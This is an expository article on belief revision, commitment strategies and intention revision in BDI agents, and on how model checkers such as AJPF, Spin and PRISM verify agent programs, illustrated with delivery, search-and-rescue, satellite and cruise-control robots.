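AGM revision suits an agent learning more about a world that stays the same, but robots work in places that change, partly because of their own actions. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that a changing world calls for a different operation, which they named update. They concluded that the AGM postulates "must be drastically modified" to describe it.

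A standard example shows the difference. An agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that the item is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells it that a person has just put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine might have been there already.

The agent starts with two possible worlds, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision eliminates the worlds that conflict with the new information, which leaves only the world with the book. Update applies the event to each world, so the world with only a book stays the same and the world with only a magazine becomes one with both. The agent is then sure there is a book but unsure whether there is a magazine. This breaks Vacuity, because "there is a book" was compatible with the agent's beliefs, and simply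 adding it to them would have ruled out the magazine.

A percept seldom shows which operation is appropriate. For example, a camera can detect a book without showing whether it was there all along. One solution is to attach times to beliefs. The agent stores "exactly one of the book and the magazine was on the table at 9:00", and then adds either "there was a book at 9:00" or "there was a book at 9:05". Only the 9:00 version implies that there was no magazine at 9:00. The designer still has to make sure that each percept gets the right time.

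### Revising more than once

The original AGM theory covers a single change, but a robot may revise its beliefs many times a minute. After each revision it needs a new plausibility ranking for the next revision, and the postulates put almost no constraints on how the new ranking relates to the old one.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) uses a method based on the work of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Each world gets a whole number that measures how implausible it is, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds ranked 0. Suppose a rover ranks "the door is open" at 0, "shut but unlocked" at 1, and "locked" at 2. It then learns that the door is shut. Both worlds with a shut door move down by 1, so the more plausible one reaches 0, and the world with an open door moves up by 1. The rover now believes that the door is shut but unlocked,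 and the new numbers determine what it will believe if it next learns that the door is locked.

This method satisfies four further postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 for repeated revision. Under one of them, if later information contradicts earlier information, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if the earlier information had never arrived. That can be too drastic. Suppose a robot hears that the lift and the east door are both working, and then that the lift is broken. The second message contradicts the first, so the robot may lose its belief about the east door, although nothing has cast doubt on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opinions still differ widely on how rankings should change.

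### When may an agent give up an intention?

An agent should not drop an intention every time its beliefs change, or it would never finish anything. It should not keep every intention forever either. Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies between which a designer can choose, all of which have the same form:

I(inevitable ◇φ) ⇒ inevitable( I(inevitable ◇φ) U *stop* )

U means "until". If the agent intends that φ will inevitably come about, then whatever happens, it keeps that intention until the stopping condition is true. The strategies differ only in this condition:

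| Strategy | Stopping condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Bφ | The agent believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | Bφ ∨ ¬B(optional ◇φ) | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | Bφ ∨ ¬G(optional ◇φ) | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals |

This "until" also allows the agent to keep the intention forever. Rao and Georgeff rule that out with a separate axiom against procrastination, which requires that the agent eventually give up every intention. They can then prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has achieved what it intended.

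The theorem guarantees only that the agent will come to believe it has finished its task. The logic also requires agents to believe that whatever they intend is possible. A blindly committed agent with an impossible task must therefore keep believing the task is possible until it falsely believes it has finished. No sensible agent could satisfy these axioms after learning that its task was impossible, which is a good reason not to specify blind commitment for tasks that may fail.

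A single-minded agent comes to believe it has succeeded only if it keeps believing, until then, that success is possible. An open-minded agent must keep success among its goals for just as long. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that an agent cannot enforce these conditions, since they depend partly on what happens in the world. For example, an open-minded agent might lose an intention because an operator changed its goals, perhaps long after the agent was verified. Proving that an agent actually succeeds also requires assuming that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and Rao and Georgeff admit that real agents often have difficulty meeting this condition.

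A designer can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means, so it can change its goals but does not keep reconsidering its plans for reaching them. These distinctions have carried over to newer systems. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that agents built around generative models keep to an adopted plan unless a defined trigger occurs, such as new evidence or a failed precondition.

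### How often to reconsider

Even a single-minded agent has to notice when its task becomes impossible, but checking takes time it could spend acting. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off experimentally in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score available.

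Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to plan, and how often it reconsidered. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, whereas a cautious agent replanned after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they dropped plans that would fail sooner and noticed new opportunities. Replanning after every step hurt performance more when planning took longer.

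For example, suppose that planning takes two units of time and each step takes one. To reach a hole ten steps away, a bold agent, which plans only once, needs 12 units, and a cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 30. If holes last for 20 units, only the bold agent arrives in time. But if the hole vanishes after the first step, the bold agent walks nine more steps to an empty square, while the cautious agent changes course at once.

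Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of the target hole. This is closer to the ideal of reconsidering exactly when doing so would change the agent's intentions. No agent can meet that ideal, because it often has to deliberate to find out whether deliberating was worthwhile.

A bold agent can break the requirement that it never intend to go somewhere it believes is unsafe. If a bold rover learns halfway to waypoint B that B is unsafe, it still intends to go there until it next reconsiders. A designer can avoid this by making the rover reconsider as soon as it forms any new belief about danger, and leaving it bold about everything else.

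### Beliefs that depend on intentions

Commitment strategies deal with one intention at a time, but intentions support each other. A household robot that intends to buy food this afternoon can plan to cook tonight, because it expects to have the food by then. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, Shoham (2009) proposed treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as two linked databases. A separate planner decides what the agent should do, and the databases must stay consistent with each other as the planner and the sensors add entries.

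Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Yoav Shoham turned this idea into a logic in 2010. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues then showed that its axioms were incomplete and that its test of whether beliefs and intentions fit together was too weak. In the 2020 version, which Icard and Pacuit co-wrote, an intention is an action paired with a time, such as "buy food at 2pm". Van Zee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of belief:

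- **Strong beliefs** do not depend on what the agent plans to do. They include beliefs about which actions are possible and what would result from them.
- **Weak beliefs** are everything that follows from the strong beliefs if the agent carries out all of its intentions.

For a robot that intends to go shopping, "the shop sells food" is a strong belief, and "I will have food tonight" is a weak one because it depends on that intention. If the robot drops the intention, it also loses the weak belief, and may then have to drop its plan to cook.

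In this theory, an agent that intends an action believes that the results will follow. It does not have to believe that the preconditions will be met. It can rely on an agent assumption that they will be, as long as it does not believe that they won't. For example, the robot can plan a dinner party before it knows whether the guests are coming, and it gives up the plan only if it learns that they are not.

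An agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs allow at least one course of events in which it could carry out all of its intentions together. Testing each intention separately is not enough. For example, a robot that can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both, could buy either one, but intending to buy both would be incoherent.

Coherence can also lead an agent to believe it will do something harmful that it never intended. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, the robot intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but can pay for both only by robbing a bank in between. Its intentions are coherent because a robbery is possible. It then weakly believes that it will rob a bank, although it never intended to. A requirement on intentions alone would miss this. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving the robot a strong belief that it will never rob a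 bank, or removing robbery from its available actions. Removal is safer, since a later revision could overturn the belief.

When new information arrives, the agent first revises its strong beliefs according to the AGM postulates, without regard to its intentions. This order prevents wishful thinking, in which an agent believes that something is possible because it intends to do it. The agent then adjusts its intentions so that they are coherent with its revised beliefs. It must adopt a new intention if it could carry it out, even if that means dropping all the others. It adds no other intentions and drops none unnecessarily, so it keeps them all if there is no conflict. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) had already proposed a similar rule against unnecessary losses, called parsimony.

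### The parcel robot

A delivery robot on the ground floor of an office building intends to collect a parcel from the mailroom on the same floor at 10:00 and deliver it to the third floor at 11:00. The robot has strong beliefs that the lift works, that the lift is its only way upstairs, and that it can reach the third floor by 11:00. It also has weak beliefs that it will have the parcel after 10:00 and that the recipient will have it after 11:00. At 9:30 it learns that the lift is out of order until the evening.

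1. **Strong beliefs change first.** The robot stops believing that the lift works. It can't go on believing both that the lift is its only way upstairs and that it can reach the third floor by 11:00. The general fact about the building ranks higher, so the robot gives up the belief that it can get there. Its belief that the parcel is in the mailroom has nothing to do with the lift and should stay.
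2. **Intentions change next.** Delivering at 11:00 requires getting upstairs, which the robot now believes is impossible. It cannot keep both intentions, and it could not keep the delivery even on its own. It can still collect the parcel at 10:00. Because it may not drop an intention unnecessarily, it drops only the delivery.
3. **Weak beliefs change last.** The robot works out again what will happen if it carries out its remaining intentions. It still believes that it will have the parcel after 10:00, but no longer that the recipient will have it after 11:00. Had it planned to pick up a signed receipt at noon, that intention would already have gone in step 2, because it could not be carried out without the delivery.

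The robot now intends to collect a parcel that it has no plan to deliver. The theory requires this because each intention consists only of an action and a time, with no record of its purpose. Collecting the parcel may still be sensible if the robot can deliver it in the evening, but the planner has to decide that and add a new delivery time.

Rao and Georgeff's strategies give different results. A blindly committed robot keeps its intention to deliver at 11:00 and might wait at the broken lift. A single-minded robot drops that intention but keeps its intention to collect the parcel, which it still believes is possible. An open-minded robot can drop both if its goal of collecting the parcel was only a means to delivering it. If the intention is to deliver the parcel *eventually* rather than at 11:00, the single-minded robot keeps that intention too, since the lift should be working by evening.

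Now suppose the robot learns only that the lift *might* be broken. In the database theory of van Zee and colleagues, it keeps both intentions, because it does not believe that the delivery is impossible. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, it has to drop the 11:00 delivery, because it no longer believes that the delivery is possible. The database approach lets agents plan before they have all the facts, but those plans rely on assumptions that may turn out to be false. A designer has to choose between the two approaches before anyone can say whether the robot's response is correct.

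The result can also depend on whether an agent processes changes together or one at a time. In another example from van Zee and colleagues, an agent intends to visit the dentist and then go out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also adopts an intention to see a film at the time of the meal. If it processes both changes together, it drops the meal and keeps the dentist and the film. If it processes the new belief first, it has to drop either the dentist or the meal. Suppose it drops the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, and the agent has lost the dental appointment unnecessarily. Agent programs often handle inputs one at a time, so they can lose intentions in this way.

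Sometimes several repairs are equally good. If the household robot can afford only one purchase, it must choose between food and cleaning equipment, and the postulates allow either. Van Zee and colleagues' concrete method keeps the earlier intention, which makes the outcome predictable but ignores how important each intention is. *Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to groups of agents and doesn't force a choice. If two agents each intend to do a job and then learn that exactly one of them should do it, the revision returns both solutions, and someone or something else must pick one before the agents act.

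### Do real agents revise their beliefs?

One objection is that these theories describe ideal reasoners. An AGM belief set is logically closed, so an agent that has one is logically omniscient. Agent programs are much simpler. They add an entry to the belief base when a percept arrives, and delete one when a percept disappears or a plan contains an instruction to do so. They don't rank possible worlds or look for the smallest change that would restore consistency.

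The gap narrows if the theory works with belief bases instead of closed sets. A belief base contains only the beliefs that an agent holds independently of other beliefs, and conclusions disappear when the agent loses the beliefs that supported them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains both beliefs. Bob's contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it and Bob believes that she won't. Agents with the same beliefs can therefore respond differently to the same news, so a verifier can't predict how an agent's beliefs will change from its current beliefs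 alone.

A better reply to the objection is that a program can meet a standard without reasoning about it. A verifier can treat the postulates as requirements and check whether the program's simple additions and deletions satisfy them. For the parcel robot, some of these requirements fit the property language that verifiers already use for agent programs:

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | □(P lift_broken ⇒ ◇B lift_broken) |
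| Consistency | □¬(B lift_broken ∧ B lift_working) |
| Coherence | □¬(B lift_broken ∧ I deliver) |
| No outdated weak beliefs | □(B parcel_will_arrive ⇒ (I deliver ∨ B delivered)) |

The last formula would catch a robot that tells the recipient to expect a parcel it no longer plans to bring. The coherence formula may be too strict, because a program usually needs a few steps to drop an intention after a belief changes. A verifier could instead require that the robot never start a delivery while it believes the lift is broken: □(A deliver ⇒ ¬B lift_broken).

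Other postulates are harder to check. Extensionality compares how an agent responds to two different inputs, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates compare different sequences of inputs. The temporal formulas used for agent programs describe one run at a time, so they cannot express these comparisons directly. Minimal change is also difficult to check because it requires comparing what the agent kept with what it could have kept. A verifier can check particular cases, such as that news about the lift never deletes the belief that the parcel is in the mailroom, but must decide in advance which cases matter.

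A program can fail a check and still be correct. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, tested ten published update methods against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and found that most of the methods violated most of the postulates. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. The postulates are therefore more useful as candidate requirements than as a fixed definition of correctness, and engineers have to justify each one for the robot they are building. Language-model agents have no belief base to query, so researchers such as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measure how the agents behave when their records no longer match the world.

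## How does a model checker search an agent's reasoning?

A requirement such as "the robot never starts a delivery while it believes the lift is broken" has to hold on every run of the robot's program. There may be infinitely many runs, and some may never end. A model checker can still cover them all if the program has a finite number of states, because it needs to explore what can follow each state only once. The loop in which an agent turns information into action determines what counts as a state and what can follow it.

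### The reasoning cycle

Programmers call this loop the reasoning cycle. An agent written in Gwendolen repeats roughly these steps:

1. **Take in percepts.** The agent adds a belief for each new percept and deletes any belief that came from a percept it no longer receives. It also collects messages from other agents.
2. **Select an intention.** The agent may have several intentions under way, and it picks one to work on.
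3. **Find a matching plan.** Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a body, which is a list of steps. A plan matches if its trigger fits the intention and its guard is true. If several plans match, the agent normally takes the first one in its list.
4. **Execute one step.** The agent carries out the top step of the intention. This may change a belief, adopt or drop a goal, or send a command to another part of the system, such as the motors.

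*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an agent that cleans rooms. Its intention to clean has two steps, going to room 1 and vacuuming it. Going to the room is itself a goal, so a matching plan puts three smaller steps above vacuuming on the stack of steps: plan a route, follow it and enter the room. A program state therefore includes the agent's half-finished intentions as well as its beliefs. Two agents with identical beliefs are in different states if only one has planned its route.

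### How AJPF explores every run

AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen agents, runs the agent's actual program. It can do this because the Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program and AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java. JPF runs a program on a virtual machine that can save the program's state at each choice, follow one option, and later return to follow the others.

Some of these choices concern timing, so if several agents run at once, the checker tries different orders in which they can take their turns. The other choices come from the environment, where the verifiers replace the sensors with a short Java program that picks percepts at random. A simulation would follow one result of each random pick, but *Verifying autonomous systems* explains that AJPF follows every possible result, regardless of how likely each percept is.

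JPF compares each state it reaches with the states it has already visited, and turns back if it finds a match. For this to work, the verifiers have to hide any data that changes without affecting the agent, such as a counter of completed cycles. Otherwise no two states would match, and the search might never finish.

To check a requirement, AJPF searches for a run that breaks it. It uses a Büchi automaton built from the negation of the requirement, a simple machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it if it breaks the requirement. Since a run can be endless, the automaton accepts it if it passes through a marked state infinitely often while reading the run. AJPF advances the program and the automaton together, usually checking beliefs and intentions at the end of each full reasoning cycle. If the automaton accepts a run, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. If AJPF exhausts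 every combination of program state and automaton state without finding a counterexample, the requirement holds on every run.

The checker refutes an "always" requirement by finding a path to a state that violates it. To refute an "eventually" requirement, it must show that the required event never happens, so it looks for a run that ends before the event, or for a path into a loop that the agent could repeat forever without the event ever occurring.

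### The searching robot

The robot that searches a collapsed building is a convenient example because it has very few percepts. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, the building is a grid of squares, and the requirement is that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

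The robot starts with the goal of being able to leave. In simplified form, its plans are:

- If it is not yet in a square, it goes to an unchecked one.
- If it detects nobody in its square, it marks the square empty and goes to an unchecked one, if there are any left.
- If it detects a person, it adopts the belief "found" and sends a message to the robot that lifts rubble. It can then leave.
- If it believes that the area is empty, it adopts the belief that it can leave.

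The robot believes that the area is empty if it knows of no square that it has not marked empty. Its only percept is whether there is a person in its current square. With just two squares, the search has these main states:

| State | Position | Person detected? | Squares marked empty | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | None | Goes to square 1, leading to 1a or 1b |
| 1a | Square 1 | Yes | None | Adopts "found", sends the message, can leave |
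| 1b | Square 1 | No | None | Marks square 1 empty and goes to square 2, leading to 2a or 2b |
| 2a | Square 2 | Yes | Square 1 | Adopts "found", sends the message, can leave |
| 2b | Square 2 | No | Square 1 | Marks square 2 empty, believes the area is empty, can leave |

The automaton checks for a state in which the robot believes it can leave but believes neither "found" nor "area empty". None of the three runs in the table contains such a state. The full search has further branches, because the percept can change again. For example, the detector may lose the person just after the robot adopts the belief "found". The robot then stops believing that a person is in its square, because that belief came from a percept. It keeps the belief "found", which came from a plan, so the requirement still holds.

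Now suppose the programmer had made a mistake in the last plan. Instead of "the area is empty", its guard is "no square is unchecked", and the plan comes first in the list. The two conditions sound equivalent, but the program never counts the robot's current square as unchecked, even if the robot has not yet dealt with what it detects there. AJPF could return this counterexample:

1. The robot knows of two squares and has searched neither.
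2. It is in square 1 and detects nobody.
3. It has marked square 1 empty, is in square 2, and detects a person.
4. It believes it can leave. It believes neither "found" nor "area empty".

The robot abandons someone it has detected because the faulty plan takes priority over the plan for reporting a person. Testing could easily miss this fault. If a tester put the person in square 1, the robot would report them correctly, since square 2 would still be unchecked. If the tester left both squares empty, the robot would correctly search both and leave.

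The correct program would still satisfy this requirement if the programmer forgot to give the robot its map. The robot would know of no squares, so there would be none it had not marked empty, and it would believe the area was empty and leave at once. A second requirement in *Practical Verification* would catch the mistake: if the robot never believes it detects a person, it eventually believes it has been in each square. AJPF's property language cannot express "each", so *Practical Verification* uses a separate "eventually" condition for every square of a three-by-three grid, and a robot without a map would fail all nine.

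### Translating agents for other checkers

Before AJPF was developed, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translated agents written in AgentSpeak into languages that existing model checkers could read, as described in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. One translation produced Promela, the modelling language of a fast model checker called Spin. The other produced Java for JPF.

Promela requires a fixed size for every data structure, so users had to declare the maximum number of beliefs, intentions, pending events and messages an agent could have. If an agent exceeded one of these limits, the verification stopped with an error. Because Promela has no text strings, the translator turned names into numbers. It also stored beliefs in channels meant for passing messages. The Java version needed few of these workarounds.

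Bordini and colleagues tried both translations on a pair of cleaning robots. The first robot searches a five-by-five grid for two pieces of garbage and carries each one to the second robot, which burns it. The first robot's arm sometimes fails to pick up a piece, but never more than twice in a row. One requirement was that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage in its square, there will eventually be garbage in the second robot's square. This fails on some runs, although it seemed obviously true. The first robot may deliver the last piece and the second may burn it before the first has updated its beliefs. The first robot then still believes there is garbage in its square, but no more garbage will ever reach the second robot's square. The error was in the requirement, which did not allow for a belief being briefly out of date.

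Dennis and colleagues later rewrote the cleaning robots in Gwendolen and checked one of the same requirements with AJPF:

| Checker | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin, on the Promela translation | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,100 |
| JPF, on the Java translation | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | about 3.5 |
| AJPF, on the Gwendolen program | 23,655 | 9 hours | about 0.7 |

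JPF changed between the second and third experiments, so these times are not strictly comparable, but the gap between Spin and the others is still very large. AJPF visits far fewer states than Spin but spends over a second on each, because every step of the agent requires the virtual machine to execute many Java instructions.

### Checking a program or a model of it

Spin is fast, but its result applies to the Promela translation. If the translator contains an error, Spin may prove a property of the translation that the robot does not have. Each agent language also needs its own translator, and Dennis and colleagues describe writing one as tedious and error-prone. AJPF avoids the need for translators by providing a Java toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), that programmers can use to build interpreters for different BDI languages. An interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language, took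 about two weeks to write. AJPF can then check any program that the interpreter can run, including systems whose agents use different languages.

AJPF still uses a model of the environment, since random percepts stand in for the real one. If a language already has an interpreter, its AIL interpreter must also behave the same way, and Dennis and colleagues had not proved this for GOAL. An AJPF result about a GOAL agent therefore applies to the agent as AIL runs it, which might differ from how it runs elsewhere. Gwendolen largely avoids this problem because its designers built it on AIL from the start.

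Verifiers can combine the two approaches by having AJPF explore the agent and export the resulting model to a faster checker. AJPF builds the model by running the program, so nobody has to write a translator for each language. AJPF still has to generate every state once, which can be slow, but the combination saves time when verifiers check many requirements against the same model.

### Why the number of states explodes

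Most agents have more percepts than the searching robot. Each extra yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations, so ten percepts have 1,024 combinations, and three successive readings allow more than a billion sequences. Matching states removes many of these, but only if different sequences leave the agent in the same state. This is less likely when the agent remembers what it has perceived. If it records ten independent facts, its belief base alone can have 1,024 different contents.

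One uncertain feature can make a search much longer. In the cleaning-robot experiment in the table, the two pieces of garbage could be anywhere on the grid. When Bordini and colleagues fixed the garbage's positions, JPF's time fell from almost 19 hours to 77 seconds, and Spin's from 66 seconds to 5.

Adding agents has a similar effect. A state of the whole system includes a state of every agent, so two agents with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combined states. Dennis and colleagues found exponential growth when they added agents to simple auctions and to a program in which a manager hands out tasks. Their examples were not large, and even those that were slow to check had fewer than 500,000 states.

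*Practical Verification* reports times for agents that control satellites, on an ordinary dual-core laptop of the period:

| Agent | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| Leader of four satellites, moving into a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes 6 seconds |
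| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds |

The rows concern different requirements, so they don't measure exactly how much work a thruster adds. Checking time also depends on more than the number of states. The leader forming a line has half as many states as the satellite with one unreliable thruster but took more than twice as long to check. The researchers explain that some agents have to do much more logical inference to get from one state to the next.

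A complicated requirement takes more computation to check because it produces a larger automaton. The verifiers wanted to prove that the satellite with one unreliable thruster eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming it can repair any broken thruster. When they wrote this assumption for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. They proved the requirement for one thruster instead, so the proof does not cover two thrusters breaking together.

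One way to shrink the search is to remove the parts of a program that cannot affect the requirement, which Bordini and colleagues call property-based slicing. Another is to check agents separately. For the rescue team, the verifiers first showed that whenever the searching robot believes it has found someone, it eventually sends a message. They then took the cruder lifting robot, which assumes that moving rubble frees people, and showed that whenever it receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. If messages always arrive, these two results imply that whenever the searching robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot eventually believes that person is free. If each robot had 1,000 states, checking them separately would mean exploring 2,000 states, while checking them together could mean exploring up to a million.

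The search can be worthwhile even for a small agent. The satellite program had already been tested in simulation and on physical hardware before verification began. Model checking then revealed cases that the tests had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, and the programmers had to add new plans to handle them.

### Probabilities, bigraphs and machine-checked proofs

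AJPF can show that the searching robot never leaves without a reason, but not how often it leaves a survivor behind because its detector failed, since calculating that requires probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), a simplified type of BDI agent that software can translate automatically into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. LISA stores goals as beliefs to keep the model small. It also works on all of its active plans at once instead of selecting one intention in each cycle.

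If every plan in a LISA agent has a different triggering condition, the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. PRISM can then calculate the probability of any outcome the user describes. If some plans share a triggering condition, the agent has to choose between them, and the model becomes a Markov decision process. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of that outcome that the agent's choices could produce. The agent can also use PRISM while running to compare its options before it picks a plan.

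These answers depend on numbers the user supplies. Izzo and colleagues require a probability for every percept and for the result of every action, along with the average delay before it arrives and how much that delay varies. If the user says the detector misses one person in a hundred but it really misses one in ten, PRISM's estimate of the danger will be much too low. AJPF needs no such numbers, so its result holds however often the detector fails, but it covers only what the robot believes.

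Researchers have also modelled BDI agents as bigraphs, which are diagrams that record where the parts of a system are and how they are linked. Each step of the agent's reasoning cycle is a rule for redrawing part of the diagram. The environment can be part of the same diagram, with its own rules. As with Promela, a proof applies only to the diagram and its rules, so someone still has to show that the deployed program follows them.

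Xu also focuses on the environment in *Verifying Autonomous Agents in Dynamic Environment*. According to Xu, a simulation covers one run in one environment, and existing verification methods cover every run in one environment. Xu proposes to cover every run in every possible environment. The description of existing methods is a little unfair to AJPF, whose random percepts already allow for any environment that could produce them. In Xu's framework, by contrast, the designer lists the changes that can occur in the environment, and the checker alternates these changes with the agent's perception, reasoning and action. The framework did not yet allow new tasks to arrive while the agent was running.

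All of these methods search a limited set of states, whereas a mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person with some automatic help. Researchers have used it to prove properties of agents written in GOAL, which has a precise mathematical definition. It follows from that definition that a GOAL agent never has a goal it already believes it has achieved. The agent cannot adopt such a goal, and whenever its beliefs change, it drops any goal they now satisfy. So if the condition holds at the start, it holds after every step, for any GOAL program and any number of beliefs. A model checker could confirm this only for one finite program at a time.

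Proofs of this kind take much more human effort than model checking. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking partly because theorem proving is usually only partly automatic and needs experts. A proof about GOAL's definition also does not rule out errors in the interpreter that runs the agent.

Developers who find all of this impractical can still test their agents. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, built a prototype that runs the same agent program in a simulator and in its real setting, so developers don't have to maintain a second version for testing. Their experiments with simulated drones showed that results can be misleading if the simulator divides the reasoning cycle too coarsely. For example, if it treats a whole cycle as one event, the environment can't change between when an agent perceives something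 and when it acts. The same concern applies to AJPF, which normally advances an agent one full cycle at a time.

### Can the verified part stay small?

Fisher deals with the scaling problem by keeping the rational agent as small as possible. In the interview, Muehlhauser asked how a system with 100,000 logical rules would compare with a probabilistic network of 100,000 nodes. Fisher hoped that a suitable logical language would reduce the rules to 1,000 or even 100. The agent would request possible plans from separate planning modules and choose between them.

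This works well when a job involves only a few important decisions, as with the searching robot. But the number of rules doesn't reliably indicate the size of the search. An agent with 100 rules and 20 independent yes-or-no percepts could receive any of more than a million combinations of percepts at each reading. If every new percept doubles the work, a checker that runs 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more percepts in the same time.

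Keeping the agent small also shifts some of the verification work to other parts of the system. If a planning module gives the searching robot two routes and wrongly labels the one across a weakened floor as safe, a verified agent may still choose that route. The engineers therefore need separate evidence about the planner, which may be much larger and harder to check than the agent.

It is also unclear how long agents can stay small. Fisher expects the top-level agent to become more complex as applications grow more sophisticated, and to include several different components for reasoning and making decisions. Designers may then have to choose between letting the agent make another decision and being able to check all its decisions.

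## Why must verification cover assumptions about the environment?

Besides keeping the agent small, verifiers can shorten a search by leaving out combinations or sequences of percepts that they do not expect. The proof then applies only if the environment behaves as they expected. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much shorter the search became with an agent that runs a car's cruise control, and a later version of the same agent shows the risk.

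### Sixteen combinations or twelve

The agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. It receives four percepts: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. The agent accelerates when it believes that accelerating is safe and the driver is using neither pedal. It brakes when accelerating stops being safe. The driver can press the accelerator, but the agent obeys only if it believes accelerating is safe.

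Each percept is either present or absent, so there are 16 combinations. An unstructured environment model lets any of them arrive whenever the model supplies new percepts. A structured environment model uses verification assumptions to rule some out, and Ferrando and colleagues chose two:

- **The driver accelerates only when it is safe.** This removes the four combinations in which the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, and leaves 12.
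- **The driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit.** This restricts the order of percepts. Six of the 12 combinations include "at the speed limit", and none of those six can arrive until the driver has accelerated at least once.

They then checked this requirement:

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it must always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking, so it may not stay in danger forever without braking. The initial belief (the first "B safe") is needed because the agent starts to brake only when it stops believing that it is safe, and a car that never believed this would never brake. The agent comes to believe that it is braking just before it sends the command to the brakes, and the requirement does not test the agent assumption that the brakes work.

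The agent met the requirement in both models:

| Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Structured | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |

The two assumptions cut both the number of states and the checking time by about 60%. For a larger agent, verification may not finish without assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues also verified an agent that drives a simulated version of the Mars rover Curiosity between four waypoints. The agent has eight percepts, which gives 256 combinations, and the checker ran out of memory in the unstructured model. With nine assumptions, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption is that a command to open the rover's mast always leads to the percept that the mast is open, so the proof applies only if the mast never jams.

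Even an unstructured model contains some assumptions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* treats reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts change only when the agent acts. Its model therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road while the agent is still choosing a plan. An unstructured model also includes cases that look impossible, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. *Practical Verification* calls it debatable whether such cases are superfluous, because a faulty sensor could report both.

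### The agent that passed and crashed

In the first experiment, the assumptions only saved time, since the agent met the requirement without them. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program because they reasoned that an autonomous car should not override its driver. Their agent had refused to accelerate in unsafe conditions and would brake even while the driver was accelerating, so they removed both restrictions.

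The modified agent fails verification in the unstructured model because the car never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation. It passes in the structured model because the first assumption excludes exactly those runs. Ferrando and colleagues then ran the modified agent in a motorway simulator, which lets the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions, and found that doing so could cause a crash. A runtime monitor reported the broken assumption when the driver broke it.

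The checker gave the same verdict on the structured model for both agents, although the first assumption only shortened the proof for one agent but made the proof possible for the other. To tell these cases apart, a verifier can drop an assumption and run the check again. If the proof then fails, it depended on that assumption. Rerunning the check takes 12 minutes for the cruise control but may not be feasible for the Mars rover, because the search doesn't finish without the rover's assumptions.

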